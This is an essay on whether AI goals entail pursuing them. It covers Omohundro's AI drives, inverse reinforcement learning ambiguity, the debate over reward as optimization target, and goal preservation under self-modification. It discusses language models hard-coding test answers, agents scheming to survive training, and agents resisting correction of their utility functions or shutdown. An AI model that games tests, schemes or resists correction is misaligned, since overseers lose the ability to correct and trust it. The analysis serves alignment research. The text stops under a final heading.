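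Even the assistant that removes 97 clashes misses three. So we can't reliably predict what a system will do on a particular occasion from knowing that it has a goal, unless we also know when it tends to fail.

After training, a developer may keep a reward function's code on a disk, where nothing in the finished system reads it. A constitutivist would say that the function is now no one's goal. Someone who thinks that pursuit must be built in would call it an objective without an optimizer. Both expect the same behaviour from the system, so their disagreement is mostly about the word "goal".

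The word can still cause trouble if its meaning changes in the middle of an argument:

- Developers rewarded the system for winning, so winning is its goal.
- Anything that has a goal takes means to it, at least roughly.
- So the system will take means to winning.

The first line uses "goal" to mean whatever the reward function scored. The second is plausible only if having a goal includes pursuing it. Anyone who uses "goal" in this stricter sense in both lines has to show that the trained system pursues winning in order to establish the first, so the second adds little.

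### A desire to act on reasons

If pursuit does not come with every goal, perhaps one special desire supplies it. David Velleman proposed something like this in his 1992 essay *What Happens When Someone Acts?*. *Agency and Alienation* describes his problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". On the standard causal story, a desire and a belief cause a movement, and the person seems to be only the place where this happens.

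Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. His remarks become sharper as they talk, and the two part in anger. He later realizes that old grievances had led him to resolve to end the friendship. His desires caused the resolution, and the resolution caused the remarks, but he may feel that he took no part in it.

He suggests that the missing element was a desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire adds its own force to whichever motives seem to provide the strongest reasons, and when it does, we can say that the person acted. Suppose that on a cold morning a woman's urge to stay in bed has a strength of 5 and her urge to get up has a strength of 3, but she thinks she has more reason to get up. If her desire to act on reasons adds 4 to the urge to get up, the total is 7 and she gets up. If it adds only 1, the total is 4 and she stays in bed, even though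 she still thinks she has more reason to get up.

A desire about rationality can make someone more rational without contradicting the practical regress, because it works by motivating her, not by giving her another premise from which to draw a conclusion. If we added "I want to act on my reasons" to her list of considerations in favour of getting up, and nothing in her responded to the list, the strengths would still be 5 and 3. Velleman's desire is a dynamic in Yudkowsky's sense, and an unusually useful one because it works on whatever the person takes her reasons to be.

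It is a separate question whether this process should be called a desire. Velleman needs a motive that the agent cannot disown, because otherwise there would again be a force in her that was not her own doing. He argues that a person who steps back from the desire and asks whether to act on it is looking for reasons, so the same desire is still moving her. A passage in *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) describes the opposite possibility, that we can treat our disposition to do what we ought as one more desire, set ourselves apart from it, and choose against our better judgment. Velleman's argument works for someone who deliberates about the desire, but it is less convincing for someone who just ignores it, as people who stay in bed often do.

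### Wanting to be rational

The best-known claim that AI systems will want to be rational comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He begins with a robot whose goal is to play chess well. The robot can change its own program. A faster algorithm or a better way of learning would help in every later game, so the robot has a strong motive to look for such changes. Choosing its actions more rationally would help too. By "rational" Omohundro means maximizing expected utility as nearly as the system's computing power allows.

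He expects very different designs to converge on rationality. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he predicts that self-improving neural networks, theorem provers and evolved programs would all remove their irrationalities, partly because incoherent preferences can lead to sure losses. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for self-improving systems.

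Omohundro contrasts this process with evolution, using the example of a bird he once watched. The bird took its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Natural selection would discourage this behavior only if such bumpers were common where the birds lived. A system that could examine its own design might find a similar weakness before encountering anything that triggered it.

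The bird kept flying at the bumper, but nothing in it checked whether this was working. Omohundro's systems can make that check from the outset. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He adds that his argument about clarifying goals needs a system with "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". The practical regress is therefore no objection to his claim. It does refute the stronger claim that a goal alone would lead a system to become rational, because a system with no means-end competence would not take the means to becoming rational, however useful they were.

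Omohundro also considers systems that are irrational overall. If some parts of such a system roughly weigh the consequences of actions against their goals, he expects those parts to try to extend their rationality. He concludes that self-modification mostly leads toward greater rationality. But the parts may have different goals. Omohundro notes that people with addictions often describe two sub-personalities that take control at different times, and each could become more effective while the person as a whole stayed in conflict. He thinks there would be pressure to agree on a single utility function, just as a couple who spend their free time arguing about how to use it would both do better with a compromise. He also recognizes that one part could gain by taking over the rest.

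Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, accept that an AI could develop as Omohundro describes but think he needs further assumptions to show that it probably would. A system might regard full rationality as dangerous, because a strict maximizer sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, so a system that poorly understands its own values could permanently lose some of them. They also point out that a system that is not yet a perfect maximizer has no reason to share such a maximizer's intolerance of even small avoidable losses.

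That last observation is close to Carroll's problem, because some of the appeal of full rationality is apparent only to an agent that already accepts its standards. But it does not apply to every improvement. A system that wants to win at chess has an ordinary reason to prefer a better search, whether or not it accepts the axioms of expected utility.

The three critics also offer people as counterexamples, since many of us do little to become more rational, and some give up mental sharpness for pleasure. A commenter replied that we should expect this if rationality is only a means. Spending money on a trip to Tahiti doesn't show that someone never wanted money. The reply is good, but it also implies that a system will stop improving its coherence when further improvement would use more resources than it gains. Omohundro agrees that full rationality usually requires too much computation.

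### Improving by steps

An agent with a little competence can use it to gain more. Suppose a delivery robot plans poor routes but can test changes to its planning program. For each change, it makes twenty practice deliveries with each version, compares the average times and keeps the faster version. If every change it keeps cuts the average time by 5%, fourteen changes will roughly halve it. At each step the robot uses only skills it already has, and later versions may also be better at finding changes to test.

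A second robot lacks the tendency to keep the faster version. It has the same goal, the same list of possible changes and a full record of the test results, but it will never improve, even if we add the goal of becoming rational.

But partial competence is not always enough. The first robot may keep a harmful change after a lucky run of tests. Omohundro limits his claim to how the system judges a change, since a system with a mistaken model of the world may be wrong about which changes would help.

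Some limitations also keep an agent from seeing the benefits of removing them. Suppose that, before the greedy robot reaches the junction, we offer it a program that looks two steps ahead. Installing the program takes one step, which earns no points. If any other option earns even one point immediately, the robot will choose that option, because the 10 points that would justify installing the program are too far ahead for it to consider.

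We could avoid this problem by labelling each program with the average score of the robots that use it. If the greedy robot treated that score as the immediate value of installing the program, it would compare 10 with 3 and choose the better planner. Looking one step ahead would then be enough to acquire the ability to look two steps ahead. Whether a system's competence extends to choosing improvements matters more than how much competence it starts with.

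On Jonathan Way's account, which the encyclopedia summarizes, incoherence is wasteful because someone who intends an end but not the means still puts effort into monitoring progress toward the end. A machine that kept checking on a delivery it had never started would waste computing time in the same way. Even a modest planner might notice that it could save that time by starting the delivery or dropping the goal.

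### Turning a description into a procedure

Someone who reads a good book about planning still has to put the advice into practice every day, whereas a computer can install a planner once and run it from then on. One successful decision to install the planner can therefore replace many later decisions to be rational.

A computer that runs every file it receives can acquire a planner in this way without already having means-end competence or wanting it. The robot with the fixed habit would still turn left with the same planner in its memory, because it never runs what is stored there.

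Omohundro gives a more elaborate example, in which designers have given a system an aversion to changing its own machine code, the basic instructions that its processor carries out. The system could write an interpreter, a program that reads further instructions and carries them out, and put all its improvements into those instructions. Its original machine code would stay the same while its behaviour changed completely.

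The interpreter is also a program, so the processor still has to run it. If Achilles had been writing for a reader that carried out whatever his notebook described, a description of modus ponens would have been enough.

The habit of running programs doesn't distinguish good planners from bad ones, or from viruses. A system that wants to be more effective, and is competent enough to act on that, can compare programs and pick one that serves its goals. The goal of being rational does affect what happens in such a system, because one process already compares the options and another already runs the selected program.

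## The view that the dividing line is not fixed

Constitutivists and their opponents disagree about what connects a goal to the actions that serve it, but both assume that we can tell which part of an agent is the goal. We can do this with Stockfish because its programmers put the scores in one file and the search in another. But we can often observe only the behaviour of a person or a trained network, and the same behaviour fits many divisions into objective and planner, perhaps none of which is the true one.

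A grandfather who loses every game of chess to his granddaughter could be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants her to win, and his moves would be the same in both cases.

### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this ambiguity a mathematical form. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. Most of its methods assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often than worse ones. But people make systematic mistakes, and if they repeat a mistake often enough, these methods may treat it as a preference.

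In their formalism, a reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state of the world. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy π, so all of a person's skill and all of their biases belong to p. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if

p(R) = π.

The observer already knows π completely, including what the grandfather would play in every position against every opponent, so watching more games would add nothing.

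Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line. Suppose someone says that the grandfather cares only about humming. Let p be the planner that returns his actual policy, π, for every reward function. Then p(humming) = π, and nothing in his games contradicts the claim.

If he beats strangers, we can conclude that he is letting his granddaughter win, but only by assuming that he is equally skilled against both. The formalism doesn't require this, and allows a planner that is excellent against strangers and hopeless against relatives. Inverse reinforcement learning has an older ambiguity problem, which researchers can often resolve by observing an agent in enough environments, provided that it always acts optimally. Without that assumption, more environments may not help.

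Suppose an engineer builds a machine to pursue whatever the grandfather wants, but hasn't ruled out any reward function. The machine's regret is the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what its own policy earned. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

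Suppose that, for the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, those policies earn 10 and −10. If the machine's policy earns 4, its regret is 6. If the true reward is the exact opposite, the same policy earns −4 where 10 was possible, so its regret is 14. The two regrets always add up to 20, so at least one must be 10 or more, which is half the gap. This is the worst case over all reward functions, including the humming one. Anyone who assumes that some of them are unlikely can expect to do better, but that assumption about the man can't be inferred from his moves.

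### Why simplicity does not choose between them

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The rule has a problem here because three trivial pairs are compatible with everything the grandfather does.

| Pair | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns his actual policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
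| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move he would in fact play, 0 for any other |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move he would in fact play, 0 for any other |

He is perfectly rational under the greedy pair and as irrational as possible under the anti-greedy pair. The greedy pair's reward is much like the objective that Hubinger and colleagues gave their bottle cap.

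Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A sensible pair matches our ordinary judgments about what the grandfather wants and where he goes wrong. Given any program that outputs such a pair, a few more lines can apply the pair's planner to its reward, which gives the grandfather's policy, and a few more can build one of the trivial pairs from that policy. So the shortest program for a trivial pair is never much longer than the shortest program for a sensible one.

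However, small differences in length can matter a great deal, because the usual way of turning length into probability halves a theory's weight for each extra bit. Twenty extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. The case against Occam's razor is therefore much stronger if sensible pairs are longer than trivial ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, but they point out that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the strength of the effect for each product. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* says more simply that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information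 than the person's behaviour.

Even if that is true, the sensible pair need not be longer. A short program can print a million digits of pi, and someone who reads the program learns how the digits are produced, which they would not learn from the printout. Similarly, if the grandfather's brain combines something like a set of preferences with something like a planner, describing that combination might be the shortest way to generate his behaviour.

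The problem of reversed rewards is harder to avoid. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward what p would do with its negative. If p(R) = π, then −p(−R) = π. Negating both the planner and the reward turns either pair into the other, so simplicity gives no general reason to prefer one. A grandfather who skilfully tries to make his granddaughter win has the same policy as one who wants to win himself but always picks the moves that prevent it, and a machine built to help him would need to distinguish the two cases.

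People do make such judgments about each other, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that we did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour as well as which rewards are likely.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples are enough to give a machine the same assumptions, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". An algorithm could then begin to learn from everything else that people have written about preferences. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste. An algorithm that lacked the distinction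 between preferences and biases would treat psychology papers as more human behaviour to predict, and would miss their findings about error.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a practical workaround, which is to collect behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known. For example, we might offer the grandfather a large sum to win the next game. If he wins, we learn something about his skill, but only if we assume he wanted the money.

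### Rewards that contain the answer

Fixing the planner narrows the choice of rewards but still leaves many. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers a planner that picks better actions more often than worse ones, in a world whose workings the observer knows. Behaviour then determines the reward only up to a "potential", which can be any number Φ(s) attached to each state s. If r is the original reward, the new reward

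r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

leads to the same behaviour. Here s′ is the next state, and β is the factor by which the planner discounts rewards that come one step later. In effect, the agent receives Φ on entering each state and pays it back on leaving. Over a long route the payments cancel, apart from the one for the starting point, which is the same for every plan.

The same change does not alter a perfect planner's best plan, but it can make a greedy planner do as well as a perfect one. Suppose Φ(s) is the most reward an agent can expect from s onwards. Then r′ is 0 for a best action and negative for every other action, so a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, always picks a best action.

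Someone has to work out Φ first, which means solving the planning problem. Computers have done this for some chess endings, filling in endgame tables by working backwards from the end of the game. For positions with only a few pieces left, the most detailed tables list how many moves away a forced win is. A program that looks up the position after each legal move and picks the best entry plays these endings perfectly, although it looks only one move ahead.

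The greedy robot at the junction turned right for the same reason once the engineer awarded the 5 points immediately, but it still had to compare two numbers and choose the larger.

That comparison shows the limits of both the practical regress and the objection to it. Most of the planning can be built into the reward, so the regress does not establish how much a planner must do or where in a system planning happens. But there must still be some map from reward to action, even if it ignores the reward, as the indifferent planner does.

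### When the reward stays behind in training

A training algorithm takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the algorithm is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The algorithm and the reward function are therefore a compatible pair for the finished system and, unlike the trivial pairs, they describe how the system was produced. But the reward function stops influencing the system when training ends. If the finished system has an objective and a planner of its own, both must be somewhere in the network or the software around it.

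Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the source of the trash-collecting AI example, starts from this gap. It treats reward as a schedule of reinforcement and argues that a reward function is not the same kind of thing as a utility function. The essay drew 89 comments, some from prominent researchers who disagreed.

Paul Christiano argued that if a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour the reward-seeking policy. Suppose a programming agent earns a point for each test its code passes, and 3 of the 100 tests contain mistakes. An agent that aims for correct code fails those 3 and earns 97 points, while one that aims for points earns all 100.

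Steve Byrnes thought Turner should have claimed only that an agent will not *necessarily* try to maximize reward. Early in training, reward and task completion may coincide so closely that an agent could come to want either, or both. If it mostly wants to complete the task, and by then understands its situation, it may avoid the actions that would teach it to want reward. Lukas Finnveden replied that this is less plausible when reward and task completion always differ slightly, as they do with the three faulty tests. Byrnes answered that other features of training can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

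The outcome depends on what the system tries during training, how often the difference shows up in its rewards, and the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is easiest to accept for a system that predicts rewards while it is running and searches for actions that lead to them, because reward is then part of its planning.

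Part of the dispute was about words. Richard Ngo thought the essay put its conclusion far too strongly and that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner supposed. A co-author of Hubinger and colleagues' paper thought the paper had already made the essay's main point. Turner replied that the paper still called the reward function an objective. The co-author asked what difference this made, once both sides agreed that reward affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations. The word makes little difference to a description of the mechanism, but it could easily mislead a reader who takes "objective" to mean the finished system's goal.

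*Two notions of a goal* combines parts of both views by separating target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, which it uses to learn what to aim at. Reward is usually a success metric and not a target. The distinction matters most for agents that never stop learning. Such an agent must weigh using what it already knows against looking for something better, and the essay argues that to explain how it balances the two, we need to treat reward as a quantity it is optimizing. So whether the reward function is still part of the agent may depend on whether its training has ended. The essay also cites Singh and colleagues (2010), who argued that the most effective reward for teaching a goal is not always the one that matches the goal most closely, which is another reason not to infer a system's goal from its reward.

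By 2025, language models often cheated on programming tasks, for instance by hard-coding the expected test answers, and many people asked Turner whether this refuted the 2022 essay. Turner's reply, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, distinguishes two behaviours that people often call "reward hacking". In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. In reward optimization, it seeks the reward signal for its own sake and would, for example, overwrite the reward value if it could. Turner regards the observed cases as almost entirely specification gaming, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model modified its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

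Turner also withdrew one of the original arguments, that training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen because a system would not know about reward early in reinforcement learning. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning starts. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

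Some readers doubted that the distinction would matter much in practice. One thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 do "want" to solve the task, in a weak sense, but that "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant. Another asked why it matters whether a deployed system would overwrite its reward, since there may be no reward signal in deployment. The reply was that there may well be one if systems keep learning after release.

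Turner's answer also concedes that researchers have no reliable test for why an AI acted as it did, because different motives can produce identical behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from late 2025, works through this problem for a programming agent whose reward combines the number of tests passed with a score from another model. At least three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum:

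- The agent might seek reward, or something close to it such as keeping its influence.
- It might scheme, seeking reward only because survival through training would help it reach some later goal.
- It might have a patchwork of narrower motives that together happen to cover everything the reward function scores.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that the usual reasons for expecting a reward-seeker (its goal is simple and needs no roundabout reasoning) apply equally to several similar motives.

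Like the goals of Hubinger and colleagues' two maze agents, these motives can lead to different actions after training, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that the outcomes in deployment may then be radically different. Developers can sometimes expose the difference by credibly offering a high reward for a harmful act. A reward-seeker accepts the offer, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an agent that wants to keep its influence refuses. But *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" only as a way of modelling inputs and outputs, and does not claim that anything inside the network is structured like a motive or a belief.

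### Beliefs and values

The line between values and beliefs may be no firmer than the line between objective and planner. The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal. People often picture this as beliefs that improve with intelligence alongside a goal that stays the same. The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that agents do not divide so neatly, a point it credits Jessica Taylor with making well. The essay accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible, but denies that we should expect an AI that reflects on itself and keeps improving to keep a crude goal left over from training.

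Expected utility theory already contains a version of this problem. Suppose a walker thinks the chance of rain is 1 in 4. She would lose 12 units of utility if she got soaked and 2 if she carried an umbrella on a dry day. Her expected loss is 3 if she leaves the umbrella at home and 1.5 if she takes it, so she takes it. A second walker thinks the chance of rain is 1 in 2 but minds everything that happens in the rain only a third as much. His expected losses are 2 and 1, so he also takes the umbrella. All of his expected losses are two-thirds of hers, so the two will make the same choice every time. An observer could not detect the difference by offering them bets on the weather, because he also cares only a third as much about money he wins or loses in the rain.

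The essay's own argument is that an agent has to represent its goal in terms of a picture of the world that changes as the agent learns. "Maximize paperclips" depends on an everyday concept of bent wire, so a system with a far better theory of physics would have to keep translating between that theory and the everyday concept. The essay argues that competition would probably favour systems that avoid this extra work, and that their goals would drift towards intelligence itself.

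Goals probably do depend on concepts in this way, but the prediction holds only if this dependence causes large problems, and the problems may be tiny. For example, relativity changed how physicists understand space and time, but ships' officers who navigate by satellites with relativity-corrected clocks still have the same concept of a harbour.

*Orthogonality is expensive* draws a distinction that is easier to check in existing systems, between fully factored agents and networks trained to go straight from situations to actions. In a fully factored agent, the world model, planner and reward function are separate parts, and engineers can replace any of them and keep the rest. The trained network has no separate planner. Its skill depends on the reward it was trained with, and a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another. Both kinds of system exist, so no single answer about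 the dividing line will fit every agent.

### What behaviour leaves out

An agent may have a division between objective and optimizer even if no one can find it in the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to Stockfish's moves just as it does to the grandfather's. An observer who sees only the moves could describe the program as an indifferent planner with zero reward, or as an engine that is trying to lose and always chooses the wrong move. A programmer who reads its code finds the scoring file and the search. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from a policy, but designers can also examine the code.

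For people, the choice of division may also depend on its purpose. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares attributing preferences with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. The essay's "preference stance" instead aims to find out what people prefer so that someone can satisfy those preferences. Even with a perfect scan of the grandfather's brain, we might not know whether to treat his habit of losing as kindness we should respect or as timidity we should help him overcome. An engineer who only wants to predict what a machine will do in a new situation doesn't need to answer that kind of question.

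A trained network is harder to read than Stockfish because its parts have no labels. Each step is visible, but the reader still has to work out which numbers, if any, represent a goal. Researchers have had some success with this, such as finding signs of planning inside game-playing networks.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks inside models for representations relevant to their goals without first assuming what form the reward takes, on the grounds that the assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Beliefs raise the same difficulty as goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's behaviour only partly determines its model of the world, and examines which actions remain possible in new circumstances given that uncertainty.

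*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combines evidence from a model's internal activity with evidence from its behavior. A language model moves through a small grid drawn in text, where it must collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. When it makes a bad move, it may have misjudged the state of the grid, preferred the wrong outcome, or failed to act on what it knew. To separate these explanations, the researchers train probes, simple programs that estimate the model's beliefs from its internal activity. They can then divide the expected loss from a move into a part that better information would have removed and a part that arises because the move did not fit the model's beliefs.

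They still infer its values from its choices, using a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The probes resolve some of the uncertainty that behaviour leaves about the model's beliefs, but the estimate of its values still depends on an assumption about how values lead to choices.

Intervening on a network can reveal more than reading it. Suppose two networks move through mazes and make the same move in every situation. In the first, a small group of numbers encodes the target square. When researchers overwrite those numbers to encode a different square, the network takes a sensible route there. In the second, a thorough search finds no such group, and every edit that changes where the network goes also spoils its ability to get there. An observer who saw only the original moves could divide either network into a planner and an objective in all the ways that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.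 The researchers would have good reason to say that the first network has an objective separate from its planner, but no such reason to say so of the second.

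## Whether a goal settles its own protection

When researchers overwrite the target in a maze network, the network goes to a new square and so fails by the standard of the old target. A more capable agent might foresee this and try to stop them. It might also be able to rewrite its own target. Many writers on AI expect such an agent to keep its goal, almost regardless of what the goal is. Their argument depends on how the agent uses the goal as well as on the goal itself.

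In the same 2008 paper where he predicts that AI systems will want to be rational, Omohundro argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if its future self still pursues it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this "goal-content integrity" and lists it among the instrumental goals that would help with almost any final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the standard example of a paperclip maximizer. If a powerful agent switches from maximizing paperclips to minimizing them, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so a paperclip maximizer will want to prevent the switch.

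The argument covers only final goals. An agent whose final goal is a tidy warehouse will drop the subgoal of finding a crate once it learns that the crate is gone. Bostrom thinks keeping a final goal may matter more than survival for software, because a program can copy itself, and a copy with the same goal will continue the work.

He also describes cases in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals because its present goals favour the change. To win the trust of trading partners, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them check that it had done so. It might want to become an agent motivated by compassion. It might delete part of its utility function to save memory, if that part would almost never affect a decision.

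In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires, and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. This supports Bostrom on this point, although a bias doesn't guarantee that an agent will preserve its desires.

### Three ways to count paperclips

Suppose an agent's goal gives it one point for each paperclip. It makes 10 today, and tonight it can rewrite the goal so that idling tomorrow scores 100. It will make another 10 paperclips tomorrow if it keeps the goal, but it will idle if it rewrites the goal.

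| How the agent judges the two days | Keep the goal | Rewrite it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, correctly expecting to idle after a rewrite | 20 | 10 | Keeps it |
| By whichever goal it will have on each day | 20 | 110 | Rewrites it |
| By its present goal, wrongly expecting to go on making paperclips | 20 | 20 | Indifferent |

All three agents start with the same goal and the same opportunity, so the goal alone can't explain why they choose differently.

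*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves general versions of these results. In its model, an agent acts in the world at each step and chooses the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. It can always keep its current one. A utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

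Let h be the history so far, a the agent's action, and h′ the history after the world has responded. Each agent takes the action with the highest value of Q, which adds the score for this step to V, the expected value of everything afterwards:

- Hedonistic agent: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γV(h′)]. Here u_next is the utility function that the action installs, so the agent scores each step by the function it will have by then.
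- Ignorant agent: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γV(h′)]. The agent scores every step by its present function, u_now, and calculates V as though its present policy will stay in control.
- Realistic agent: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γV_next(h′)]. The agent again scores every step by its present function, but V_next is the value of following whatever policy the action installs.

The realistic agent keeps the paperclip goal, the hedonistic agent rewrites it, and the ignorant agent is indifferent. The hedonistic formula differs slightly from the table because the new function also scores the step on which the agent installs it. Today's paperclips might then add nothing to the score, but 100 would still be higher than 20.

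For the hedonistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy does better than installing a utility function that gives every situation a score of 1. The agent then expects a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. With γ at 0.9, that is 10. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it change its own utility function by typing a command in place of a move. Once it has given itself a permanent score of 1, it has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving its scores, and might be hard to stop. In milder cases, it would be indifferent to being switched off.

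The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent at some step. It has no reason to seek or avoid changing itself, and may change itself by accident. A Mars rover, for example, might drive into a rock and damage its computer because its plans assume the computer will keep working.

Better information would not necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still choose by the ignorant formula. Like Yudkowsky's mind, which concluded that it should rescue the toddler but did nothing, the agent would not use what it knew in its choices.

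The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function. Suppose the agent considers installing a new policy that would do worse, by that function, after some event that could happen next. The agent gives every possible event a nonzero probability, so installing this policy would lower its expected total utility, and it will choose a better one. The same reasoning applies to each later policy, so every policy the agent installs acts optimally by the original function in the situations that arise.

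This allows harmless rewrites, such as one that makes the agent compute faster. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since these agents by definition maximize it and correctly predict the effects of changing themselves. The theorem is still useful because it shows what a designer must build into the agent. They conclude that Omohundro's argument works only for an agent that can anticipate the consequences of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function.

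Even a realistic agent might cheat in other ways. The chess agent's original function rewards whatever score the interface reports, so the agent could keep that function and tamper with the interface.

Protecting a goal can also cause trouble if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers had planned for the function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent would prefer to stop learning. It might also remove any tendency to explore, since exploring usually means taking actions that it currently estimates to be worse.

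### Writing the protection into the goal

A designer might try to protect the paperclip goal by adding a penalty to it, say 1,000 points off for any rewrite. The realistic agent would keep its goal even without the penalty. The ignorant agent now keeps its goal too, because it compares 20 points for keeping it with −980 for a rewrite. The penalty works even though this agent still does not understand that a rewrite would stop it making paperclips.

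A penalty for changing its function doesn't deter the hedonistic agent, even if the penalty is a million points. The agent scores the act of installing a new function by that new function, which need not contain the penalty. This is the practical regress again. Giving an agent the further goal of keeping its goals doesn't protect them if the agent will judge the future by some other goal.

The penalty would also stop an agent from making improvements that serve its goal. Everitt and colleagues mention rewrites that save computing time and leave behaviour almost unchanged, and think it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only those. The realistic agent's utility function doesn't have to specify which rewrites are allowed, because the agent works out what each one would lead to.

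### The timing problem

The theorems concern what agents of different designs would do. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) ask in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* whether an agent that abandons its goal has made a mistake. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality, because he wants his claim to hold for agents with almost any goal, however pointless.

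In one of their examples, slightly simplified, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this, paints all day and doesn't press the button. The next day the wall stays half-painted, but she no longer has the goal of painting it.

Southan and colleagues hold that Marian is never means-irrational. On the first day she has the goal and paints. On the second day she neglects the painting, but painting is no longer a means to anything she wants. They accept that pressing the button would have helped her finish the wall, and that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it. They deny only that means-rationality requires keeping it. They also do not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

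The argument leans on a "wide-scope" reading of means-end coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* uses the example of someone who intends to stay in power and believes that this will happen only if he intends to kill his rival. Write E for having the end, B for having the belief, M for intending the means, and R for "rationality requires that":

- Narrow scope: if E and B, then R(M).
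- Wide scope: R(if E and B, then M).

On the narrow reading, if the ruler has the end and the belief, rationality requires him to intend the killing. On the wide reading, it requires only that he not have the end and the belief without the intention. He can comply by intending to kill his rival, by giving up the end of keeping power, or by revising his belief. The main attraction of the wide reading is that it does not imply that a would-be murderer ought to go ahead.

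The reading also has problems. If the ruler can't change either his end or his belief, he can comply only by intending the killing. If we also assume that people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought, it again follows that he ought to intend the killing. An AI with a goal locked into its code would be in a similar position, whereas one that can edit its goal can always comply by dropping it.

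Another objection is that the wide reading treats all three ways of complying as equally good. Dropping an inconvenient belief seems less rational than taking the means, and dropping the end may look more like escaping the requirement than meeting it. Several philosophers have defended the wide reading against this objection. The timing problem needs some such defence, because it arises only if giving up a goal is a legitimate way to comply.

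The ignorant agent does not believe that keeping its goal is necessary for tomorrow's paperclips, so it violates neither reading of means-end coherence when it rewrites the goal. Coherence is therefore not enough to make an agent protect its goal, even on the narrow reading. The agent must also predict correctly what it will do.

### Whether Marian fails on the first day

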